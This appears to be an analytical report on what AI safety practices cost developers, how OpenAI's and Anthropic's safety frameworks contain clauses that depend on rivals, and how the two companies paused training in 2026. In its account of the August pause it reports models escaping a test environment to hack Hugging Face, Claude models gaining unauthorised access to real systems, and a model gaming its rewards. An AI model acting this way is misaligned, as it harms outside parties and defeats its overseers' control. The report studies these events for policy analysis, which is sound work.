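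Pausing training slows capability progress. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and on 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, similar to the slowdown from monitoring half of a developer's research for a year. The comparison is rough because smaller training runs continued during the pause. OpenAI still benefited from the pause, because it used the two weeks to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. A planned pause can also prevent a longer, forced one.

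Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, according to Constantin. A pause differs from most other safety practices because it cannot run in parallel with the training it interrupts. If every developer stops for two weeks, nobody falls behind, but a developer that stops alone may lose as much as two weeks to each rival that keeps going.

### What customers will pay for

Customers reward some kinds of safety, which lowers the net cost of providing them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how large this effect is. In the paper's model, one developer supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such mistakes damage an agency's reputation or lead to fines. The developer and the agencies can each reduce them by paying for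 more safety training data, and the developer recovers its spending through a fee it negotiates with each agency.

An agency's cost per sale is *a* + *b*/*n*^*β*, where *a* is the cost that more data doesn't reduce, *n* is the amount of useful safety data behind its chatbot, *b* is the cost of mistakes when there is little data, and *β* measures how quickly more data reduces that cost. The agency buys data until a little more would cost as much as it saves.

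A safer chatbot also lets an agency take business from its competitors. This benefits the agency but not the agencies as a group, so competition leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. If there are five agencies, *β* is 1, and their services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), his formulas imply that they aim for about 53% more safety data than would maximise that profit.

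However, more competition does not always increase safety, because it also reduces each agency's sales and so leaves less to gain from improving the product. With the same numbers, going from two agencies to five lowers the amount of safety data each one aims for by about 17%.

The developer has a weaker incentive. Its safety work benefits every agency, but negotiation gives it only part of the value. Suppose it captures half, charges a subscription, and has general data that carry over only partly to the agencies' particular tasks (*ρ* = 0.5 in the model). It then chooses a quarter of the safety level that would maximize the industry's profits, as long as the agencies are still buying their own data. The agencies would jointly pay for more safety, but each negotiates its own fee, so the developer never receives the extra money.

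The developer in this model has no competitors, so something other than a race holds back its safety spending. Tsoy also sketches a case with several developers, in which competition would reduce their fees but leave their safety investment unchanged, as long as customers found it hard to switch. If so, developers would be wrong to blame competition for their underspending on this kind of safety.

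The model covers ordinary mistakes but not catastrophic risks. It also assumes that extra safety data never make an AI model less useful. The experiments on reasoning models support this assumption only when developers choose their methods well. Within those limits, Tsoy finds that requiring a minimum level of safety would raise investment, but a very strict requirement would reduce profits and might drive the developer out of the market.

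Customer demand does much less to support a safety practice when the danger falls on someone other than the customer. A business will pay for an agent that doesn't delete its files, but it has little reason to pay for a filter that stops a different customer from making a weapon, or for a test of whether the model would sabotage its own developer. Customers may never learn that a developer has skipped such a test. Developers therefore bear more of the cost of practices aimed at the worst outcomes, and the argument from rivals is most tempting for those practices.

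### The practices ranked

Training pauses and delayed releases can put a developer behind its competitors, and it may not catch up. Alignment training and protection against theft may well strengthen its position. The ranking of practices in the middle of the table is less certain because developers have published so few measurements.

| Practice, from highest net cost to lowest | Net cost to the developer | What the developer gets back | Strength of the evidence |
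|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing training alone | High: up to the full length of the pause | Time to repair safeguards, and perhaps fewer forced stops | Strong that it takes time, weak on how much capability it costs |
| Delaying a release | High in sales if rivals have a similar product, low in capability | Time to fix faults before customers meet them | Moderate: the loss is plain, its size is not |
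| Containing models during research | Moderate to high while the developer rebuilds its systems, lower later | Fewer attacks by its own models | Moderate: OpenAI reports serious delays but gives no figure |
| Tests that training or internal use must wait for | Moderate, and rising as developers test earlier | Warning before a model can do harm inside the company | Weak: developers rarely publish the days lost |
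| Monitoring | Low to moderate: about 5% of research speed if it covers half of research compute | Use of models that would otherwise be too risky to run | Fairly strong on compute, though from one developer's estimate |
| Refusals and filters | Low to moderate, mostly in lost sales | Less misuse | Weak: old comparisons between products that differed in other ways |
| Tests that run alongside launch preparations | Low | Early discovery of faults | Moderate on the principle, weak on actual delays |
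| Publishing a system card | Very low | Some trust from customers and outside experts | Weak, but the work involved is small |
| Protecting weights from theft | Low, and probably negative for a developer with a long lead | A lead that rivals cannot steal | Weak: nobody has published the friction or the chance of theft |
| Alignment training | Close to zero, and often negative | A more useful product | Fairly strong for small open models, mostly developers' own statements at the frontier |

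## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

Developers' safety frameworks consist largely of conditional commitments, which are promises that depend on a stated event. Usually the event concerns the developer's own model. For example, if the model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must add certain safeguards. A few commitments depend on what other companies do. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival is careless, and Anthropic promises its strictest precautions only when it is well ahead or its competitors are careful too.

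### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity. If a model reaches "Critical" capability in any of the three areas, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

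The exception applies if another developer builds or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards. This could raise the danger to the world so much that OpenAI's own precautions would make less difference. OpenAI could then lower the safeguards it requires, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the rival has done.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
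- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The change can apply only in the area where the rival was careless, so a reckless release in biology would not excuse weaker cyber safeguards. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for reducing risk but stated the exception more bluntly: "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to that line.

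OpenAI's reasoning is most convincing for deliberate misuse. If ten groups wanted a model's help with a weapon, and nine would switch to an unguarded rival when OpenAI's model refused, OpenAI's filters would stop only one of the ten. If the filters also blocked thousands of legitimate biologists, OpenAI could reasonably ask whether the filters were still worth keeping.

The reasoning is much weaker for a model that acts against its developer's wishes. If a rival loses control of its model, OpenAI's model is no less dangerous, and the world then has two dangerous models. OpenAI requires separate safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models, but the exception covers both.

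OpenAI also takes rivals into account, less conspicuously, in its ordinary release decisions. A group of its leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient. The group considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what rivals have released and how well they appear to have protected it. A careless rival could therefore affect a release decision without OpenAI using the exception or meeting its four conditions. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, though it may redact or summarise it.

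Under its framework, OpenAI judges whether a model helps novices make biological weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline prevents one kind of drift. If OpenAI compared its models with the latest ones instead, each release by a rival would make OpenAI's next model look less dangerous.

### Whether the exception is still in force

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with Californian and European law. The company said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI).

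The newer document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while the Preparedness Framework covers risks of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and the newer document's rules for accepting risk contain no exception for a careless rival. This gives some protection if OpenAI loosens the Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI largely decides what level of risk is acceptable.

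On 18 August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes OpenAI described that day would all strengthen safeguards, and it did not mention the exception for rivals. OpenAI was still using the April 2025 framework to classify Astra on 1 September, two days before the model's general release, so the exception was still in force.

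### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to make them safe. The policy sorted precautions into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 covered models that could help people make biological weapons, and Anthropic planned to define ASL-4 and higher later.

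Anthropic wanted the policy to influence governments and other companies as well as itself. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would add the safeguards and use its evidence to persuade others to do the same. It expected some of the later requirements to be impossible for any company to meet alone, but hoped that by then the danger would be obvious enough for governments to help.

The promise always had an exception. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in consultation with governments in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building AI that was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe.

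In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception in a footnote to its policy. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. OpenAI adopted a similar exception six months later. OpenAI notes that some of its new safety reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy. The resemblance between the two exceptions suggests that companies can copy loopholes from each other as well as safeguards.

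Anthropic also weakened parts of the policy for reasons unrelated to rivals. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, saying the promise added unnecessary complexity. That May, the same month it activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its ASL-3 security had to stop. According to Anthropic, few employees could steal a model, and its main concern in biology was many users getting past the filters. Some of these decisions may have been sensible, but they show that a developer can relax its rules without an exception based on what rivals do.

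### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0, which separates the steps the company plans to take regardless of what others do from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations "unilaterally".

The difference between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it promises to do alone is largest for models that could automate AI research. It recommends that the industry be able to make a strong case that even the best-resourced governments could not steal such a model and use it for catastrophic harm. On its own, Anthropic promises to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish reports. It expects to lead the industry but does not guarantee how safe models this advanced will be.

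The company could more easily achieve the recommended security if its competitors made the same promises. Anthropic writes that developers under a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. An agreement could therefore reduce how much model security each developer needed.

An appendix sets out three commitments that depend on competitors:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that the danger is contained. The commitment ends when it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
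- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make this case, or will be able to when it builds one, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay its own work if necessary.
- **A competitor finds a better safeguard.** If Anthropic can adopt the safeguard at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so. It does not promise to delay anything in the meantime.

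In the basic racing model, a leader facing a fully hostile rival can slow down by as much as its lead. Under the first of these commitments, Anthropic would do much the same, but only if its lead were large, so the commitment would seldom apply in a close race. The commitment to match careful competitors might apply just as rarely, because a single careless developer near the frontier would release Anthropic from it. Even if each of four competitors independently had an 80% chance of having strong safeguards and proving it, the chance that all four would do so is only 41%.

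Anthropic says it expects at least one close rival to be careless, and in that case the appendix does not require a delay. If the company goes ahead partly because its competitors are already creating the danger, it must publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If this comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Because the trust's members have no financial stake in the company, their approval is a better check than the chief executive's alone.

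### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The Center for AI Safety made the loss of Anthropic's pause commitment one of its main charges against the company in November. Anthropic staff had encouraged outsiders to take the promise seriously. Evan Hubinger's October 2023 essay "RSPs are pauses done right" presented responsible scaling policies (RSPs) as a practical way to get companies to commit to pausing. Anthropic's own summary of the October 2024 version of its policy refers to its "commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards (Anthropic).

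Anthropic gave three practical reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Models passed the quick biology tests, but longer laboratory studies were inconclusive, and better models had arrived by the time those studies ended. Second, governments had shown little interest in safety rules. Third, some of the old requirements looked impossible for one company to meet without help. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest level of protection against theft as "currently not possible".

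None of these reasons depends on what competitors do. A developer with no rivals would have the same trouble interpreting biology tests or stopping the world's best hackers, but it could still keep a promise to pause by waiting until its tests and security improved. The case for abandoning the promise therefore also depends on the claim that waiting would let less careful rivals take the lead.

Anthropic says that the earlier policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That overstates how strict the policy was, since the October 2024 footnote already allowed the company to take a careless rival into account, provided that one existed or was expected. Since February, Anthropic has not had to meet the full industry standard even if no careless rival exists.

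In Anthropic's defence, it had always described the policy as a living document, and it changed the rules before reaching the higher safety levels. It also rejected the easier option of defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that its existing safeguards would pass, which Anthropic says would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Instead, it published the standard it thought necessary and admitted that it might not meet it, which let outsiders see any gap between that standard and the company's safeguards.

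The timing still gives critics reason to suspect that Anthropic rewrote the policy to avoid work the old one would have required, though the suspicion is weak. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the old policy's two thresholds for automating AI research, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. But it admitted that this was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. If it had decided the other way, it would have had to explain how it had dealt with the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

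By its own account, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before the old policy required a pause, so it did not ignore a requirement in force. Critics are right that the withdrawal removed much of the promise's value. A promise to pause alone matters most when competitors keep going, because it adds very little if everyone stops. Anyone who joined or supported the company because it would pause even if competitors continued can no longer rely on that.

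### Changes up to July 2026

Readers soon asked whether the new policy prevented Anthropic from pausing in cases the appendix did not cover. In April, version 3.1 confirmed that the company could still pause. The July version says that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, but does not promise to (Anthropic).

Version 3.2, at the end of April, gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in its public risk reports.

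The most important changes concern the phrase "highly capable". Anthropic's promises to delay when it leads, and to match careful competitors, apply only to models that fit this description, so a change in the definition also changes when those promises take effect. In version 3.0 a model qualified if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4 it can qualify in either of two ways:

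- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, probably because AI is automating the research, and the trend looks likely to speed up further.

Doubling the speed of progress means making two years' progress in one. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold, not 18-fold. Anthropic measures the change against the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI was contributing much to the research. The threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed constant or slowed because of another bottleneck.

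The change is reasonable in one respect, because if AI's help only offsets other slowdowns, progress may not be about to accelerate out of control. But it also means that AI could do much of the work on its successors without triggering the commitments about competitors. METR has already found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Whether that speedup counts towards triggering them depends on which earlier period Anthropic compares it with and what it expects to happen next, and the company makes both judgements itself.

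### Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI's Charter

Google DeepMind put the same idea in more general terms in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It argued that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every developer with similarly dangerous models adopts them. It therefore presented them as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar. Google DeepMind did not name a specific action by a rival that would have to come first, and it did not promise to stay more careful than the least careful developer.

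Meta's framework from the same month had no comparable exception, but rivals could still affect Meta's decisions because of how the framework defined danger. A model reached the highest risk level, at which Meta would stop development, if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe such as a biological attack. If a competitor's model already made the attack possible, Meta's model might no longer meet that definition, and Meta could apply weaker safeguards to it without changing its policy. OpenAI drew on Meta's framework when it wrote its own criteria, but avoided this problem by comparing models with the tools available in 2021.

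OpenAI made a very different promise in its 2018 Charter. The company said it was worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race with too little time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

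OpenAI's Charter reverses the argument from rivals by treating a competitor's lead as a reason to stop racing. In the basic racing model, this promise would reduce OpenAI's enmity towards a careful leader to zero. A leader that trusted the promise could choose complete safety without fear that OpenAI would overtake it, however small its lead.

A leading developer would have to be very trusting to rely on OpenAI's promise, however, because OpenAI itself decides whether a competitor is safety-conscious, has good values and is close enough to success. Companies tend to believe that they are the most careful, so OpenAI could sincerely conclude that no competitor ever qualifies. The promise would be more useful if an outside body made that decision, or if OpenAI had named the projects it was willing to help.

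### Reciprocity and escape clauses

A promise that depends on what rivals do can be a form of reciprocity. In the assurance game, a developer that publishes a promise to match a careful competitor removes one reason for that competitor to race. Threatening to race if a competitor does can also help, as it did in the long races that Han and colleagues modelled.

OpenAI's exception does not work as this kind of threat. A threat deters a rival from being careless by leaving it worse off if it is, but OpenAI promises to loosen its safeguards only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and to stay more careful than the rival. A careless developer would therefore have very little to fear from OpenAI's response. The conditions make the exception less dangerous, but they also mean its main effect is to give OpenAI more freedom.

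Whether a clause is mostly reciprocity or mostly an escape depends on the answers to four questions:

1. **Can outsiders see the trigger?** If they cannot, a developer may use the clause when it should not, or fail to act when it should. Competitors also cannot tell what they would have to do to earn restraint.
2. **Who decides that it has been met?** A company under pressure to release a model is a poor judge of whether its rivals have given it an excuse.
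3. **Does the clause only loosen, or does it also tighten?** If bad conduct by rivals lowers a developer's safeguards but good conduct never raises them, the clause can only make the developer less careful.
4. **Is there a floor?** An absolute floor is a set of safeguards that the developer keeps whatever happens. A relative floor only keeps it above somebody else.

| Text | Can outsiders see the trigger? | Who decides? | Loosens or tightens? | Floor |
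|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Partly: they can see a rival's progress but will disagree about its values | OpenAI | Can only restrain OpenAI | Not needed, since the promise cannot loosen anything |
| Anthropic's footnote on rivals (October 2024) | Partly: released models, but few internal safeguards | Anthropic | Only loosens | None stated |
| Google DeepMind's framework (February 2025) | Barely: no specific event | Google DeepMind | Only loosens | None stated |
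| Meta's "uniquely enable" test (February 2025) | Partly: they can test released models | Meta | Mostly loosens as rivals advance | Whatever Meta requires at its lower risk levels |
| OpenAI's exception (April 2025) | Partly: released models, but few internal safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, on internal advice and with oversight by a board committee | Only loosens | Relative: above the careless rival |
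| Anthropic's appendix on competitors (July 2026) | Rarely | Anthropic | Mostly tightens, but the promise to delay lapses with its lead | Anthropic's own plan |
| Anthropic's process for going ahead because rivals pose the danger anyway (July 2026) | Partly: Anthropic publishes its reasons, with redactions | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy, plus the board and trust if rivals play a major role | Loosens | Anthropic's own plan |

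No developer lets an outsider decide whether the trigger has been met. Anthropic's trust comes closest to filling that role, but it is part of the company's governance, and the policy does not specify who determines whether rivals have played a "major role" in a decision. If the chief executive thought the rivals' role was minor, the trust might never have to vote.

Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its commitments about competitors apply. This matters more for tightening precautions than for loosening them, because a company that needs "strong evidence" before becoming more careful will do nothing when the evidence is unclear, even if all its competitors are careful.

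Anthropic's own plan sets a firmer minimum standard for some dangers than for others. For biological and chemical weapons, the company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which is fairly close to an absolute minimum. For models that automate research, the plan mostly lists projects, and completing them would not guarantee any particular level of safety. The company can also revise the goals on its safety roadmap, though it says it will try not to make them less ambitious simply because it has failed to meet them.

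OpenAI's relative floor depends on how careless the rival is, and it is especially hard to apply at the Critical level, the highest. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that when OpenAI published the framework, it had not yet decided which safeguards a model with Critical capability would need. OpenAI promised to halt development until it had decided. If a rival carried on with no serious safeguards, almost any precaution OpenAI took would be more protective than the rival's.

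### When two developers hold the same clause

Suppose two developers, A and B, both score 10 on a scale of safeguards. Each may lower its own level if the other is less careful, but must stay one point above the other. If both have accurate information, the damage is limited. If B drops to 8, A may drop to 9. B then sees that A is more careful, so the rule doesn't allow B to go any lower.

The result changes if each underestimates the other, which is likely when a company can see its competitor's accidents but not most of its precautions. Suppose each sees only 80% of the other's safeguards and lowers its own to one point above what it sees:

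| Move | The other developer's true level | What the mover sees | The mover's new level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lowers its safeguards | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| B responds | 9 | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| A responds | 8.2 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| B responds | 7.6 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Eventually | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Both companies end up at half their original level, though neither was ever careless by its own standards. At every step, each believes it is a full point more careful than the other. This is a small security dilemma, because both want to be the safer company but each misreads the other's conduct.

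If developers see a fraction *k* of each other's safeguards and keep a margin of *m* points, the decline stops at *m*/(1 − *k*). With a margin of one point, it stops at 5 if each sees 80% of the other's safeguards, and at 2 if each sees 50%. At 90% the result is 10, so neither would lower its safeguards at all. OpenAI's conditions that it rigorously confirm what a rival has done and share information about its own safeguards may therefore matter more than its promise to stay ahead of the rival. An absolute floor would also work, since if both had promised never to go below 8, they would have stopped there whatever they believed about each other's safeguards.

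A third developer can make safeguards decline much faster. If it had safeguards of only 3 and everyone could see this, A and B could both drop straight to 4 without misjudging anyone. Anthropic warned that if a careful company paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Those developers can also set the level of safeguards when careful companies define their minimum only relative to rivals.

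OpenAI's condition about overall risk might prevent this, but only if somebody adds up the effects across developers. Suppose five developers each treat an increase of less than one percentage point in the yearly chance of disaster as too small to be meaningful. If each drops a safeguard and this adds 0.8 points, the total rises by four points without any of them breaking its promise.

Clauses that only tighten have the opposite problem. If two developers each promise to be careful once the other is, they keep their promises whether both are careful or both are careless, so both can stay careless indefinitely while each waits for the other to start. One of them has to become careful first, without a guarantee that the other will follow, so the unconditional part of a developer's policy matters even when most of the policy is conditional.

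Anthropic's promise to copy better safeguards can start an improvement more easily because it applies when a single competitor makes progress. If B developed a cheap filter that raised its level from 5 to 6, A would try to adopt it. If A then added a better monitor, B could copy that. But this works only for safeguards that cost A no more than they cost B, and neither company would have to delay a model while it caught up. The promise would do little to spread a long pause in training.

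### Have developers used these clauses?

No developer is publicly known to have invoked an exception that depends on rivals being careless. If OpenAI had invoked the one in its Preparedness Framework, it would have had to acknowledge the change publicly. When OpenAI became concerned about Astra in August 2026, it strengthened its safeguards and paused some training.

The lack of a public announcement is weaker evidence about the other ways rivals can affect a decision, because outsiders would not necessarily be able to detect them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can consider what competitors have released whenever it judges a new model, and Meta could have classified a model as less dangerous because a similar one already existed.

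Anthropic said in both February and July that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while less careful ones continue, had not yet arisen. By then it had already dropped its promise to pause alone, partly to prepare for that situation. The clearest case of a developer loosening a commitment because of its rivals was therefore a change to the policy itself. Anthropic's board must approve such changes after consulting the trust, and the company publishes a record of them, so the public could at least see the change. OpenAI could similarly lower its ordinary requirements when it rewrites its framework. It would then no longer need the exception, and the exception's four conditions would not apply.

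## OpenAI's training pause of August 2026

In July 2026 Sam Altman said that a security breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, Axios reported. OpenAI then delayed its next model and held back its largest training run, while its closest rival said publicly that it had no need to stop. The episode is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that no developer can slow down alone.

### What OpenAI stopped

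In July, OpenAI models that it was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release while it strengthened its safeguards. The company described the pause in a post on 18 August, but Altman's remark suggests that the pause began in July.

Astra, which had played no part in the breach, gave OpenAI another reason to slow down. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The company slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its own framework required. It also voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra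 model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for a future version of Astra, for more than two weeks. It restarted the run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. The company set those requirements itself and mentioned no outside body that had to approve the restart. It did not publish when the hold began. The hold lasted 38 days if it began with the disclosure of the breach on 21 July, or 21 days if it began with the Astra results. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

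Much of OpenAI's work continued, including other research and customer products, according to Fortune (2026). The company did not announce a halt to pre-training. Constantin reports that Altman said new models would still come out soon and that the pause would affect later ones. The pause was a partial slowdown, so some news reports overstated it by saying that OpenAI "halted development of its models".

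### Anthropic's quieter pause

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report in which it argued that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as publicly diverging, with OpenAI now looking the more cautious.

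In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some reinforcement learning on unreleased models. For several weeks it had stopped using its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. It had also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of those models. Anthropic could say this was consistent with its report, since most of its training had continued, but few readers of that report would have guessed that it had paused anything.

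| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Discloses the Hugging Face breach and pauses some training around this time | Begins looking for similar incidents of its own |
| 30 July | | Reports three incidents and pauses higher-risk training environments around this time |
| 7 August | Slows work on Astra | |
| 14 August | | Says its most capable models do not require a pause |
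| 18 August | Announces its two-week pause | |
| 28 August | Restarts its largest run | |
| 31 August | | Discloses its own pause |
| 1 September | Confirms that Astra is at the Critical level | Releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| 3 September | Releases GPT-6 Astra | |

The two pauses probably overlapped, but each company was reacting to its own models' behaviour, and neither seems to have slowed down because the other did. OpenAI's disclosure did prompt Anthropic to search for similar incidents, and Anthropic found three in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The racing models in earlier sections mostly deal with how a developer responds to a rival's speed. Here a developer slowed down because it learned from a rival's accident that its own models might be dangerous.

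Anthropic had also slowed parts of its work earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. If OpenAI didn't know about these steps, it could not have responded to them. Fudenberg and Koh identify this problem in cases where developers can race or hold back without their rivals seeing it.

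Competition over products continued throughout. Anthropic designed its September models to interrupt legitimate work less often. It said they would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60% less often on cybersecurity (Axios, 2026). At the same time, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might stop legitimate tasks by mistake.

Anthropic also released Mythos 5.1 without first letting Britain's AI Security Institute test it as usual, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic has not explained the decision. The company may have been rushing, but some people thought it was aligning itself with the Trump administration.

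*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as the second leading developer to reveal a pause, so Google, Meta and xAI had apparently announced nothing similar by 2 September. This is weak evidence that they continued at full speed, since Anthropic had paused for weeks before announcing it.

### What the pause cost

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after saying it would slow the model's development. It had not given a release date beforehand, so outsiders cannot tell how late the release was.

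Astra then topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, with a score of 169. It stayed there until 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. On 17 November Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. OpenAI had the highest-scoring public model soon after the pause and was about level with Anthropic two and a half months later.

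These scores rule out a collapse, but they are too coarse to show the likely effect of a two-week pause. The best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about half a point every two weeks. Between the releases of Astra and Fable 5.2, it rose five points in 67 days, or about one point every two weeks. Even if all progress at OpenAI had stopped for 38 days, the company would have lost only 1.5 to 3 points at these rates. A rough tie could easily hide a loss of that size. Without the pause, OpenAI might have been slightly ahead in November instead of level.

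Astra's score is even weaker evidence of what OpenAI lost by pausing. The model was already performing extremely well in early August, before OpenAI restarted its largest run. Any loss from holding back that run would appear in later models. GPT-6.2 Astra might be one of them, but only if the run contributed to it.

There is no sign that OpenAI's customers left in large numbers. Eight days after Astra's release, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra had left it short of compute. OpenAI may still have lost sales during the weeks when Astra was unavailable, but no published figure separates any such losses from other effects on its revenue.

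The delayed share sale could have cost OpenAI more, although its connection to the pause is unclear. Altman attributed the delay to safety work, but OpenAI was already behind Anthropic in its preparations on 2 September, according to Axios, and might have listed later anyway. Anthropic went first, with the largest initial share sale on record. OpenAI can still sell shares later, so it hasn't necessarily lost the money. The delay matters more because OpenAI doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030.

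Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, suspected that OpenAI's measures would have caused a strong market reaction if the company had already been listed. A rough test came on 30 November, when Anthropic, 11 days after its shares began trading, announced that it was delaying pre-training of its latest model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading in a newly listed company cannot show that investors welcomed the delay, but they clearly did not treat it as a disaster.

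Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused. OpenAI had recently lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other senior people who had worked on safety or alignment. Freedman's claim is impossible to check, and some staff left after the pause anyway, including David Robinson. But if he is right, the pause helped OpenAI keep researchers, which partly offset the lost training time.

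### Why OpenAI held back

Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause. Axios later paraphrased the company as saying that its new safety measures were "not simply a reaction" to the breach but part of a wider tightening of standards as its models improved. Both accounts are plausible because the company made two decisions for different reasons. It stopped some training after its models had attacked another company, because continuing could have led to a second attack. It slowed Astra after a worrying test result, before the model had harmed anyone.

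The Astra decision is better evidence that a developer will hold back because of a predicted danger. But it came less than three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach, while the company was under intense scrutiny, and it is hard to know whether OpenAI would have been as strict under less scrutiny. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses at both companies but wrote that next time they should happen "proactively", before any loss of control.

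Reputation probably mattered too. In mid-September Altman said that OpenAI's greater focus on safety would have a cost, but that maintaining confidence in American AI companies was worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Nolan thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers would leave. The pause was still real despite this motive, and a developer gives up less by being cautious if caution earns trust. But a pause designed to reassure people may end once they are reassured, whether or not the models are safe.

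Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists explanations that cynics might give. Leading developers might want to keep out new competitors, cut their spending before selling shares, or hide that they have run out of compute.

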